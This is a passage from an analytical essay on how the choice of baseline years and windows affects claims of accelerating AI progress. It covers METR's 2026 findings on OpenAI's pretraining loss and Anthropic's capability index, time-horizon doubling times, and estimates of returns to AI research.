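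Faster growth in training compute is therefore an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration. Compute used to answer questions is harder to rule out. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more of it around when reasoning models appeared. Effective compute counts only training, so any gain from longer answers appears as algorithmic progress.

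## The accelerations reported in 2026 and the baselines they use

In November 2026 METR published three findings that seem to show AI progress speeding up. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as before, and Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's first estimate. "Before" means a different span of years in each case, and each acceleration is a ratio of two slopes:

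R = g_late / g_early

If the later slope is R times the earlier slope, a small error in the earlier slope changes this ratio R times as much as an equal error in the later slope. Larger reported accelerations therefore depend more on the baseline.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. Its loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the series, as Epoch AI had done with its capabilities index. They found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Their fit excluded an unreleased internal model. METR now puts the speedup at about four to ten times, depending on how an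 analyst fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If the earlier slope is off by 0.01 a year, the ratio could be as low as 4.9 or as high as 13. The same error in the later slope would change the ratio only to 6.6 or 7.5.

GPT-3.5 has a large effect on the earlier slope. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but thezvi points out that it then changed little in the almost three years to GPT-5.2. The next table shows how the ratio changes with the models chosen to start and end the baseline. It uses the slope between those two models instead of a fitted line, keeps the later slope at 0.156, and dates GPT-3.5 to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

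| First model | Last model | Fall in loss per year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.5 | 0.051 | 3× |
| GPT-3.5 | o3 | 0.037 | 4× |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | 9× |
| GPT-4 | o3 | 0.004 | 41× |

All four baselines end in the first half of 2025. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, so a baseline that ends with it is steeper than one that ends with o3, released seven weeks later.

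A change of tokenizer may also have flattened the baseline. The tokenizer cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, and the loss is an average over those pieces. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the loss rises even if the model is just as good. With 4% fewer pieces, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.868 under the old tokenizer, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.04 instead of less than 0.01. The later slope would stay the same if all the later models share a tokenizer.

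The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test text is small.

The ratio also understates how much the growth of effective compute would have to change. Under a simple scaling law with irreducible loss E,

yearly fall in loss = α·(L − E)·g

where g is the growth of effective compute in log points a year. The same growth therefore lowers loss by less and less as L approaches E. If loss averaged about 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it, a slope 7.1 times as steep requires effective compute to grow 7.8 times as fast with E at zero, and 9.7 times as fast with E at 0.6. This growth includes physical compute as well as better algorithms.

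### The argument that OpenAI was catching up

A simple explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then recovered. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI had a new model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

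gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary research, and then scale up quickly with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of the report.

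METR's slopes add up to a fall of about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. If the 2026 improvement includes work held up during the stall, 0.06 is a better estimate of the underlying pace than either 0.022 or 0.156. It is still almost three times the baseline slope, but the stall lowers that slope too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both came out before the stall, but they were released less than four months apart, which is too short a gap to estimate a normal rate.

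Some of the early improvement in 2026 only returned loss to an earlier level. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Loss then fell well below that level, so the later part of the decline needs another explanation, such as the delayed research or the larger training runs that gw describes.

These readings give very different forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68–0.70, according to overfeed.news, and its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five months at METR's later slope, 14 months at 0.06 a year, and more than three years at the earlier slope.

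#### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026, which allowed a comparison between OpenAI and a company whose loss had not stalled in the same way. METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll summarises the changes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's stayed relatively flat.

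This fits gw's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their levels and slopes are not directly comparable. Dividing each company's later slope by its earlier one removes a simple difference in scale, but not the bias that would arise if, for example, recent training had improved prediction of code more than of other writing.

#### Why the capability indices show no break

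A lower loss should usually make a model more capable, yet neither the ECI nor METR's capability index (MCI) has a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A model that reasons more effectively over a long answer can score higher on benchmarks with almost no change in loss. The researchers think the balance between lower loss and better use of output has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Because both indices let models write as much as they need, capability could have risen steadily while loss was flat, and kept rising at the same rate once loss began to fall. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, and the note had less review than its full reports.

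Evidence from open-weight models supports part of the idea. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the capability growth in these models therefore came from something other than lower loss.

That split probably doesn't apply to OpenAI before 2026. If lower loss had accounted for half of OpenAI's capability growth, a sevenfold speedup in that half would have roughly quadrupled the overall growth rate. If it had accounted for only a tenth, the overall rate would have risen by about 60%, and a slowdown in post-training gains could have hidden the increase. The smaller share is more plausible because OpenAI's loss barely changed in the years when its benchmark scores rose rapidly.

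### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private information than the loss analysis. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them.

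The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as during the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

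When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the original analysis understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

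News coverage made the baseline less clear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as "a year ago". A year before that article was November 2025, which falls in METR's fast period, whereas METR compared against the average pace of the preceding 19 months.

#### What the ratio implies for algorithms

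METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than capability did, as with the break of April 2024. Let s be the share of baseline growth that came from compute. If compute kept growing at the same rate and the effect of effective compute on the index stayed constant, then

acceleration of algorithmic progress = (R − s) / (1 − s)

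On the original ECI scale, the 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues put s at about 45%. Algorithmic progress would then have become 2.6 times as fast if R is 1.9, 1.7 times as fast if R is 1.4, and 1.2 times as fast if R is 1.1.

METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, so readers can't use them to check this calculation. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to METR, the redactions covered a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for any part of the conclusion that the AECI scores do not support.

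Small differences in the ratio can matter for policy. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of that report. Lowering the baseline slope by 2% would raise that figure above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

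### One break at each company

nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's break in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI as well as in AECI, may be the same change that OpenAI went through in 2024. The industry frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if it had doubled its pace at both breaks.

People attributed the 2024 break to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were an unlikely explanation because they were then too weak to help much with research. Many people now credit coding agents for Anthropic's break, but nostalgebraist sees no reason why a similar change at another company should need a different cause.

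If nostalgebraist is right, METR's baseline covers a period before Anthropic made a change that OpenAI had already made. The AECI scores of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 points a year, and at about 18 points a year from o1 to o3. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives METR's recent trend for Anthropic as 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier pace but only 1.2 to 1.6 times OpenAI's pace in those two periods. Each OpenAI rate comes from just two models, and the higher one includes the jump that reasoning models brought.

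In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also suggested that Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, might simply have caught up. Another explanation he gave was an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, so it could have been about five times as large. METR's finding on compute is evidence against more compute as a cause of the faster trend, though one large training run could still have produced a jump.

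METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration, so nostalgebraist's explanation of the original break remains possible. By October 2026 it attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this is a subjective estimate and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. The reasoning explanation also covers several changes, some of which Anthropic could have adopted well before others. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more compute for answers, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months.

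#### A jump and a smaller change of slope

dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's AECI graph with different trend lines and different selections of models. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so dprkay expected a jump when it arrived. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, and the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. But a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also matches the data well. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the change of slope starts ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

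| Analysis of AECI scores | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and change of slope at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and change of slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The estimated rate also depends on which models are included. Without Mythos, the recent trend for the remaining models is 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27–29 points a year for Mythos models. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was training its smaller models on output from Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while.

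dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as the baseline for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice as fast. The graph cannot settle this. dprkay had to guess which unnamed models belonged to the Mythos family, and acknowledges that the error bars are large enough for the apparent changes to be noise.

### Time horizons on different windows and tasks

Estimates of time-horizon growth have changed because later windows exclude the slower early years and because METR has revised its tasks. METR's original report estimated a doubling time of seven months, using models from 2019 to 2025. It also noted that horizons might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models, as *METR Time Horizons* explains.

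*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives figures for separate years on METR's task suite. The table lists them beside METR's own estimates.

| Estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 2019–2025 | Original | 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR's original estimate for recent models | From 2024 | Original | 3–5 months | 5–16× |
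| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | Original | 6.1 months | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | Original | 4.4 months | 6.5× |
| METR's later update | 2024–2025 | Revised | 3.5 months | 11× |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Recent models, to November 2026 | Newer, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

The effect of the choice of years is clearest in the estimates on the original tasks. ryan_greenblatt gives an average doubling time of 210 days for the whole record, and growth in 2025 was about 56% faster than that in log points. ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2024 is 6.1 months, while METR's for 2024 onwards is three to five months, a gap that also shows how little we can conclude from a handful of models.

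METR's later update added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. On the revised tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was about 3.5 months, which is within the range METR had found for 2024 onwards on the original tasks. Most of the change from seven months to 3.5 therefore seems to come from leaving out the years before 2024 rather than from the new tasks.

The November 2026 estimate is almost the same as that update's. Horizons kept growing quickly, but these two estimates show no further acceleration during 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks again. A rough check with endpoints gives a slower rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, based on a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours on the newer tasks by November 2026.

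Errors in the human task times have a smaller effect on the doubling time than the choice of years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for the uncertainty from timing only a few people per task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

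ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that would affect the slope. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. Horizon estimates for later models depend more on these tasks, so METR would be underestimating those horizons and the true doubling time would be shorter.

The time-horizon scale may also distort comparisons between periods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

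If the time horizon doubled every seven months and reached one hour in March 2025, it would have grown from two to 30 minutes between roughly spring 2022 and August 2024. Horizon growth in those years would then overstate the growth in ability, so the acceleration since 2024 would look larger if the baseline were measured in difficulty instead of minutes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real research are far shorter than METR's and grow far more slowly. Naam used ECI scores to project a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal research tasks, which is about 12 minutes. The gap is a serious reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of ordinary work, but it comes from different tasks and gives little evidence of whether growth has sped up.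 Naam's growth comparison for OpenAI covers only June to October, and even a 3.6-month doubling time would have little more than doubled the horizon in those four months.

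## What the window does to estimated returns to research

Estimates of r, the returns to research, rely on a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

gA = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

where A is efficiency, gA is its growth rate in log points a year, and I is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

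The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up as A rises when r is above 1, and slows down when r is below 1. This is because AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research, so I is proportional to A, and gA is proportional to A^(λ − β). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that this reasoning leaves out experiments, which also need compute. This threshold of 1 applies exactly only to the efficiency of running AI, while many estimates of r use the efficiency of training it.

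### When dividing two growth rates gives r

The usual estimate of r is gA/gI, where gI is the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time shows when this works:

γ = λ·gI − β·gA

Here γ is the growth rate of gA, so it is positive when progress is accelerating. If progress is steady, γ is zero and gA/gI equals λ/β. In general,

r = gA/gI + γ/(β·gI)

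If the parameters are fixed, the simple ratio therefore understates r in a window where progress accelerates and overstates it in one where progress slows. The same result can be written without β, whose value depends on how the analyst measures efficiency:

r = (gA/gI) / (1 − γ/(λ·gI))

The correction can be large. If progress rises from 3× to 10× a year over three years, γ is about 0.25. If research input also grows by 0.85 log points a year and λ is 0.6, the value in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), then r is 1.9 times the simple ratio.

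Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reach a similar conclusion by solving the Jones equation exactly. The ratio works well when research input keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small. They recommend it only for rough calculations. Estimating θ, β and λ separately requires efficiency figures for at least four dates, but for most kinds of AI software researchers have only one average growth rate.

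### Changing the years for output and input

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research input using OpenAI's growth since November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. Compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, so the paper gives it a weight of 0.67, which makes the growth rate of research input (gI) about 1.15. The paper estimates software progress at 1.1 log points a year, or 3×. Dividing this by gI gives 0.96, just below the threshold.

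In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho called the 3× rate overly conservative and gave 10× as his best guess. With the same input growth, this raises the ratio to 2.0. Ho expected the change to raise estimates of r "several-fold", but the ratio uses growth in log points, so it rises only by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

With this input growth, r equals 1 when software progress is 3.2× a year. That rate is well inside the 95% interval for language models in 2012–2023, which is 1.8–6.4× a year and implies an r between 0.5 and 1.6.

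These figures apply when compute, one of the inputs to research, keeps growing. If AI automated research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this multiplies r by labour's share, about one-third, which cuts r from 0.96 to 0.32 at 3× a year and from 2.0 to 0.67 at 10×. The corrected r would exceed 1 only if software progress were faster than 30× a year. If this correction is right, neither 3× nor 10× would lead to self-sustaining acceleration.

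#### Output from one period, input from another

Ho and Whitfill's input series covers 2022–2025, but the 3× rate comes from language models released in 2012–2023. This mismatch matters if research input grew more slowly before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The next table uses a made-up input growth rate of 0.5 log points a year for the earlier period and Ho and Whitfill's 1.15 for the later one. For software progress, it uses assumed steady rates of 3× a year in the earlier period and 10× a year in the later one.

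| Software progress | Divided by earlier input growth (0.5) | Divided by later input growth (1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period, 3× a year | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| Later period, 10× a year | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Estimates of r are about 2 when progress and input growth come from the same period. Dividing the earlier progress by the later input growth gives a value below 1, and dividing the later progress by the earlier input growth gives 4.6.

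Using the same years for both series may not be enough, because efficiency growth takes time to respond when research input starts growing faster. Suppose r is 2, λ is 0.6, and input growth rises from 0.5 to 1.15 log points a year. The Jones equation then implies that the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth would average only 1.3 over the first three years. A window starting in late 2022 could therefore understate r.

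The estimate of r also depends on how research input is measured. When Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as the input for language models, their central estimate of r was 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimates from the paper count and the OpenAI series therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although both use roughly the same rate of software progress.

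Neither input series is clearly right. Many papers on language have no effect on leading models, while OpenAI's staff and compute leave out the outside research it builds on. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones in a new field, because they start from a lower base. Tadepalli reports growth of about 0.86 log points a year for staff at leading AI companies, but 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, for research and engineering staff across the sector. Dividing his rate of efficiency progress by the first figure gives 1.07, and dividing it by the second gives 4.4.

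### The years behind the published estimates

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, measure how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI used these records to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains possible. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues recommend models that allow for such jumps, because models that assume smooth progress can give biased estimates.

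Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly. Each estimate combined a broad prior assumption with a single average rate of progress, so the data could not show whether progress was accelerating. Choosing an input measure may be hard even with a longer series. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming effort had no effect.

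The table lists the main estimates and the years and data each one uses. The OpenAI row shows the ratio calculated above, before any correction for fixed compute.

| Source | r | Efficiency series | Input series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests of changes to Stockfish over the same period |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Average rate for ImageNet, about a decade from 2012 | Yearly counts of computer-vision papers |
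| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Average rate, 2012–2023 | Yearly counts of language papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 0.96 | Average rate, 2012–2023 | OpenAI's compute and staff, 2022–2025 |
| Forethought | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | ImageNet from 2012, adjusted to about 2030 | Computer-vision researchers |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Half from April 2024 to November 2025, half from series starting in 2012 | Staff at leading AI companies since late 2022 |

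Tadepalli acknowledges that his estimate is "a mismatched ratio". His r would be 1.36 if he had used only the 2024–2025 fall in inference compute, 1.15 with only the 2012–2023 language-model rate, and 0.10 with only the gains that do not grow with scale. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. In his model, r above 1 is not enough to sustain it, because AI must also take over new research tasks fast enough.

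#### How Forethought reached 1.2

Forethought started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made several adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to work with | 1.7 |
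| Software moves closer to its limits by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The hardware adjustment depends directly on the choice of years. Forethought multiplied r by 9/16, the ratio of the nine-month doubling time that Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study estimated for ImageNet to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown estimated. It attributed the gap to Hernandez and Brown's holding performance fixed, which should exclude methods that help only at larger scales. But the studies also cover different years and use different models and statistical methods, and the nine-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out 16 months.

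Starting Hernandez and Brown's series at one of its two 2017 records gives a doubling time of 12 months, and starting at the other gives 22 months. Forethought's final estimate would have been about 1.6 with the first and about 0.9 with the second. The choice of 2017 model can therefore move the median across the threshold, although both results are well within the published range of 0.4 to 3.6.

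### What a recent acceleration implies for r

The bias formula assumes that θ, β and λ stayed fixed and that the analyst measured all the research input. These assumptions limit how quickly progress can accelerate. Since β·gA is positive, γ must be less than λ·gI. With λ at 0.6 and input growth of 1.15 log points, the pace of progress could at most double in a year, and only if ideas did not get harder to find. A sudden doubling would require a change in θ or a jump in research input.

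If AI already does most of the research, a value of r above 1 makes each improvement speed up the next. At Forethought's central values, however, each doubling of efficiency would shorten the next doubling time by only about 3%. Starting from the three-month doubling time that Forethought assumes, the pace would rise by about 15% in the first year. For the pace to double in a year through this feedback alone, r would have to be about 2.5, even if AI did all the research from the start.

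Most of the early acceleration from automation would come from the extra research that AI supplies. Forethought assumes that replacing human researchers with far more numerous and faster AI systems would make software progress about eight times as fast, before any effect of r. Progress could speed up during that transition whether r is above or below 1, but r determines whether it keeps accelerating afterwards.

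Progress can also speed up when researchers find a new approach, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that makes each hour of research more productive. In the Jones model this is a rise in θ, which leaves r unchanged. The faster pace fades as the easier improvements run out. If θ doubled in a field that had been growing steadily, with the same λ and input growth as above, the pace would be 33% above its old level after one year and 14% after two.

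Over those two years, the simple ratio would instead be too high, by about 40% on average, so a true r of 0.8 would look like 1.1. An analyst who knew only that progress was faster in the recent window than in earlier ones, and raised the ratio to correct for acceleration, would make the error worse.

Staff counts leave out work done by AI. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research input, which is reasonable for much of the period he studied. It would be a poor assumption for late 2026 if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI tools doubled each researcher's effective labour over one year, input growth would rise from 0.86 to 1.55 log points, and the same rate of efficiency progress would imply an r of 0.59 instead of 1.07.

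Different evidence would support each explanation. After a one-off rise in θ, the pace should fall back even though research input keeps growing as before. If the measure of research input leaves out AI labour, that labour should show up in records of how much research AI systems do. The clearest sign of returns above 1 would be progress that kept accelerating after human staff and compute stopped growing and AI had already taken over the research. Companies that are still hiring and buying chips cannot provide that test. More than one explanation may be correct, since a new training method can produce AI systems that then contribute to research.

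### Scale-dependent gains and frequent measurement

Some algorithms, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. An estimate of r can count these additional savings as a result of research, although they would not have appeared if compute had stayed fixed. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concluded that this dependence on scale made a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, despite his higher estimate of the rate of progress.

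In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees about the direction of the bias but argues that it is probably small. He guesses that AI companies compare their latest algorithms with ones from only a few months or a year earlier, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

His made-up example compares a 2025 model trained with 10^25 FLOP and a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the newer model with 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of larger training runs, it could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

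Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, going from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers r by 24%, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. The bias in Davidson's own example is therefore large enough to change the answer near the threshold. The same correction matters less when progress is faster. If the company had recorded a 10× gain, removing the same factor would lower r by about 13%.

The size of the bias also depends on how much the new algorithms benefit from scale. In Davidson's example, their advantage over the old ones grows in proportion to C^0.26, where C is training compute. The exponent was 0.39 in the experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs. With that exponent, the 3.3× gain would shrink to 2.2× at fixed compute and r would fall by 36%, though most years probably do not bring a change as important as the transformer.

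More frequent measurement does reduce the problem. Suppose the improvements in Davidson's example arrived evenly over the year, and the company compared each quarter's algorithms with the previous quarter's. Training compute would grow by only about 1.3× between comparisons, and the bias over the year would drop from 0.29 log points to about 0.07, well under a tenth of the total gain. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for quarterly measurements but less so for yearly ones.

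Forethought's estimates offer less support for the published estimates of r, the returns to research, most of which use efficiency series that cover many years. Forethought estimates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training compute growing as it actually did, compared with 155-fold at constant compute. Holding compute constant halves the growth rate in log points, which would also halve r. Applied to Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimate for language models, that correction would reduce r from 1.89 to about 0.95. The correction is rough because the years differ and the result depends on the level at which compute is held constant.

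Frequent measurement also doesn't show whether researchers would have found the new algorithms without more compute. Larger experiments can make a promising method easier to recognise, and each increase in hardware may have given researchers new easy improvements to find. With a fixed stock of chips, those improvements could run out. But Forethought also suggests that if compute stopped growing only after reaching a much higher level, researchers might still have many unexplored methods that work at that scale. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. Those figures would show how much the larger training runs inflate the measured gains, but not how many of the algorithms researchers would have discovered without those runs.

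## Rolling windows and the risk of cherry-picked endpoints

A rolling window leaves less room for choosing convenient dates, because the analyst applies one window length to the whole record:

1. Choose a length, such as two years.
2. Fit a line to the observations in the first two years, and note its slope and interval.
3. Move the window forward by a fixed step, such as six months, and fit a new line.
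4. Repeat until the window reaches the end of the record.
5. Plot the slopes, with their intervals, against the date of each window.

The slope for each rolling window can be plotted at the window's midpoint or its end. Plotting it at the end makes a change in the rate of progress appear later than it happened, because a slope estimated over a two-year window takes a year to get halfway to the new rate.

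The next table applies the procedure to the 17 records that Epoch AI used for its April 2024 break test. The intervals assume independent errors.

| Two-year window | Records | ECI points per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to November 2023 | 5 | 14.6 | 1 to 28 |
| June 2022 to May 2024 | 5 | 3.1 | −4 to 11 |
| December 2022 to November 2024 | 6 | 5.6 | −2 to 14 |
| June 2023 to May 2025 | 8 | 17.6 | 14 to 21 |
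| December 2023 to November 2025 | 12 | 16.0 | 14 to 18 |

Taken at face value, the slopes show fast progress, then slow, then fast again. Much of this pattern depends on GPT-4, which is the last record in the first window and the first record in the next two. If its score were five points lower, at about the bottom of its interval in Epoch AI's later data, the five slopes would be 10.5, 7.5, 9.4, 17.6 and 16.0. That looks more like a steady rate followed by a faster one.

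### Overlapping windows

Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their slopes are not separate pieces of evidence. For evenly spaced observations with independent errors, the correlation between two slopes is

ρ = 1 − 3δ + 2δ³

where δ is the distance between the windows as a fraction of their length. Two-year slopes one month apart have a correlation of 0.88. A year of rising monthly estimates can therefore come from one or two unusual models.

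The correlation is 0.28 for windows that start six months apart and −0.25 for windows that start a year apart, even though the latter still share half their data. It turns negative because an unusually high score in the shared year raises the slope of the earlier window, where it falls near the end, and lowers the slope of the later window, where it falls near the start. One overestimated model can therefore produce an apparent acceleration followed by an apparent slowdown. Only windows that don't overlap have independent errors, and a four-year record contains only two such windows of this length.

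### A hump or a lasting shift

A level jump raises the rolling slope only while the jump is inside the window. A trend break raises the slope gradually to a new level, where it stays. The table shows how much each adds to a two-year slope, using a made-up jump of four points and a made-up break that adds six points a year.

| Months since the event | Added by the jump | Added by the break |
|---|---|---|
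| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 0 | 6.0 |

After a year, a one-time jump and a sustained acceleration produce the same rolling slope, so an analyst has to wait to see whether the slope falls back or keeps rising. A shorter window gives an answer sooner but is noisier.

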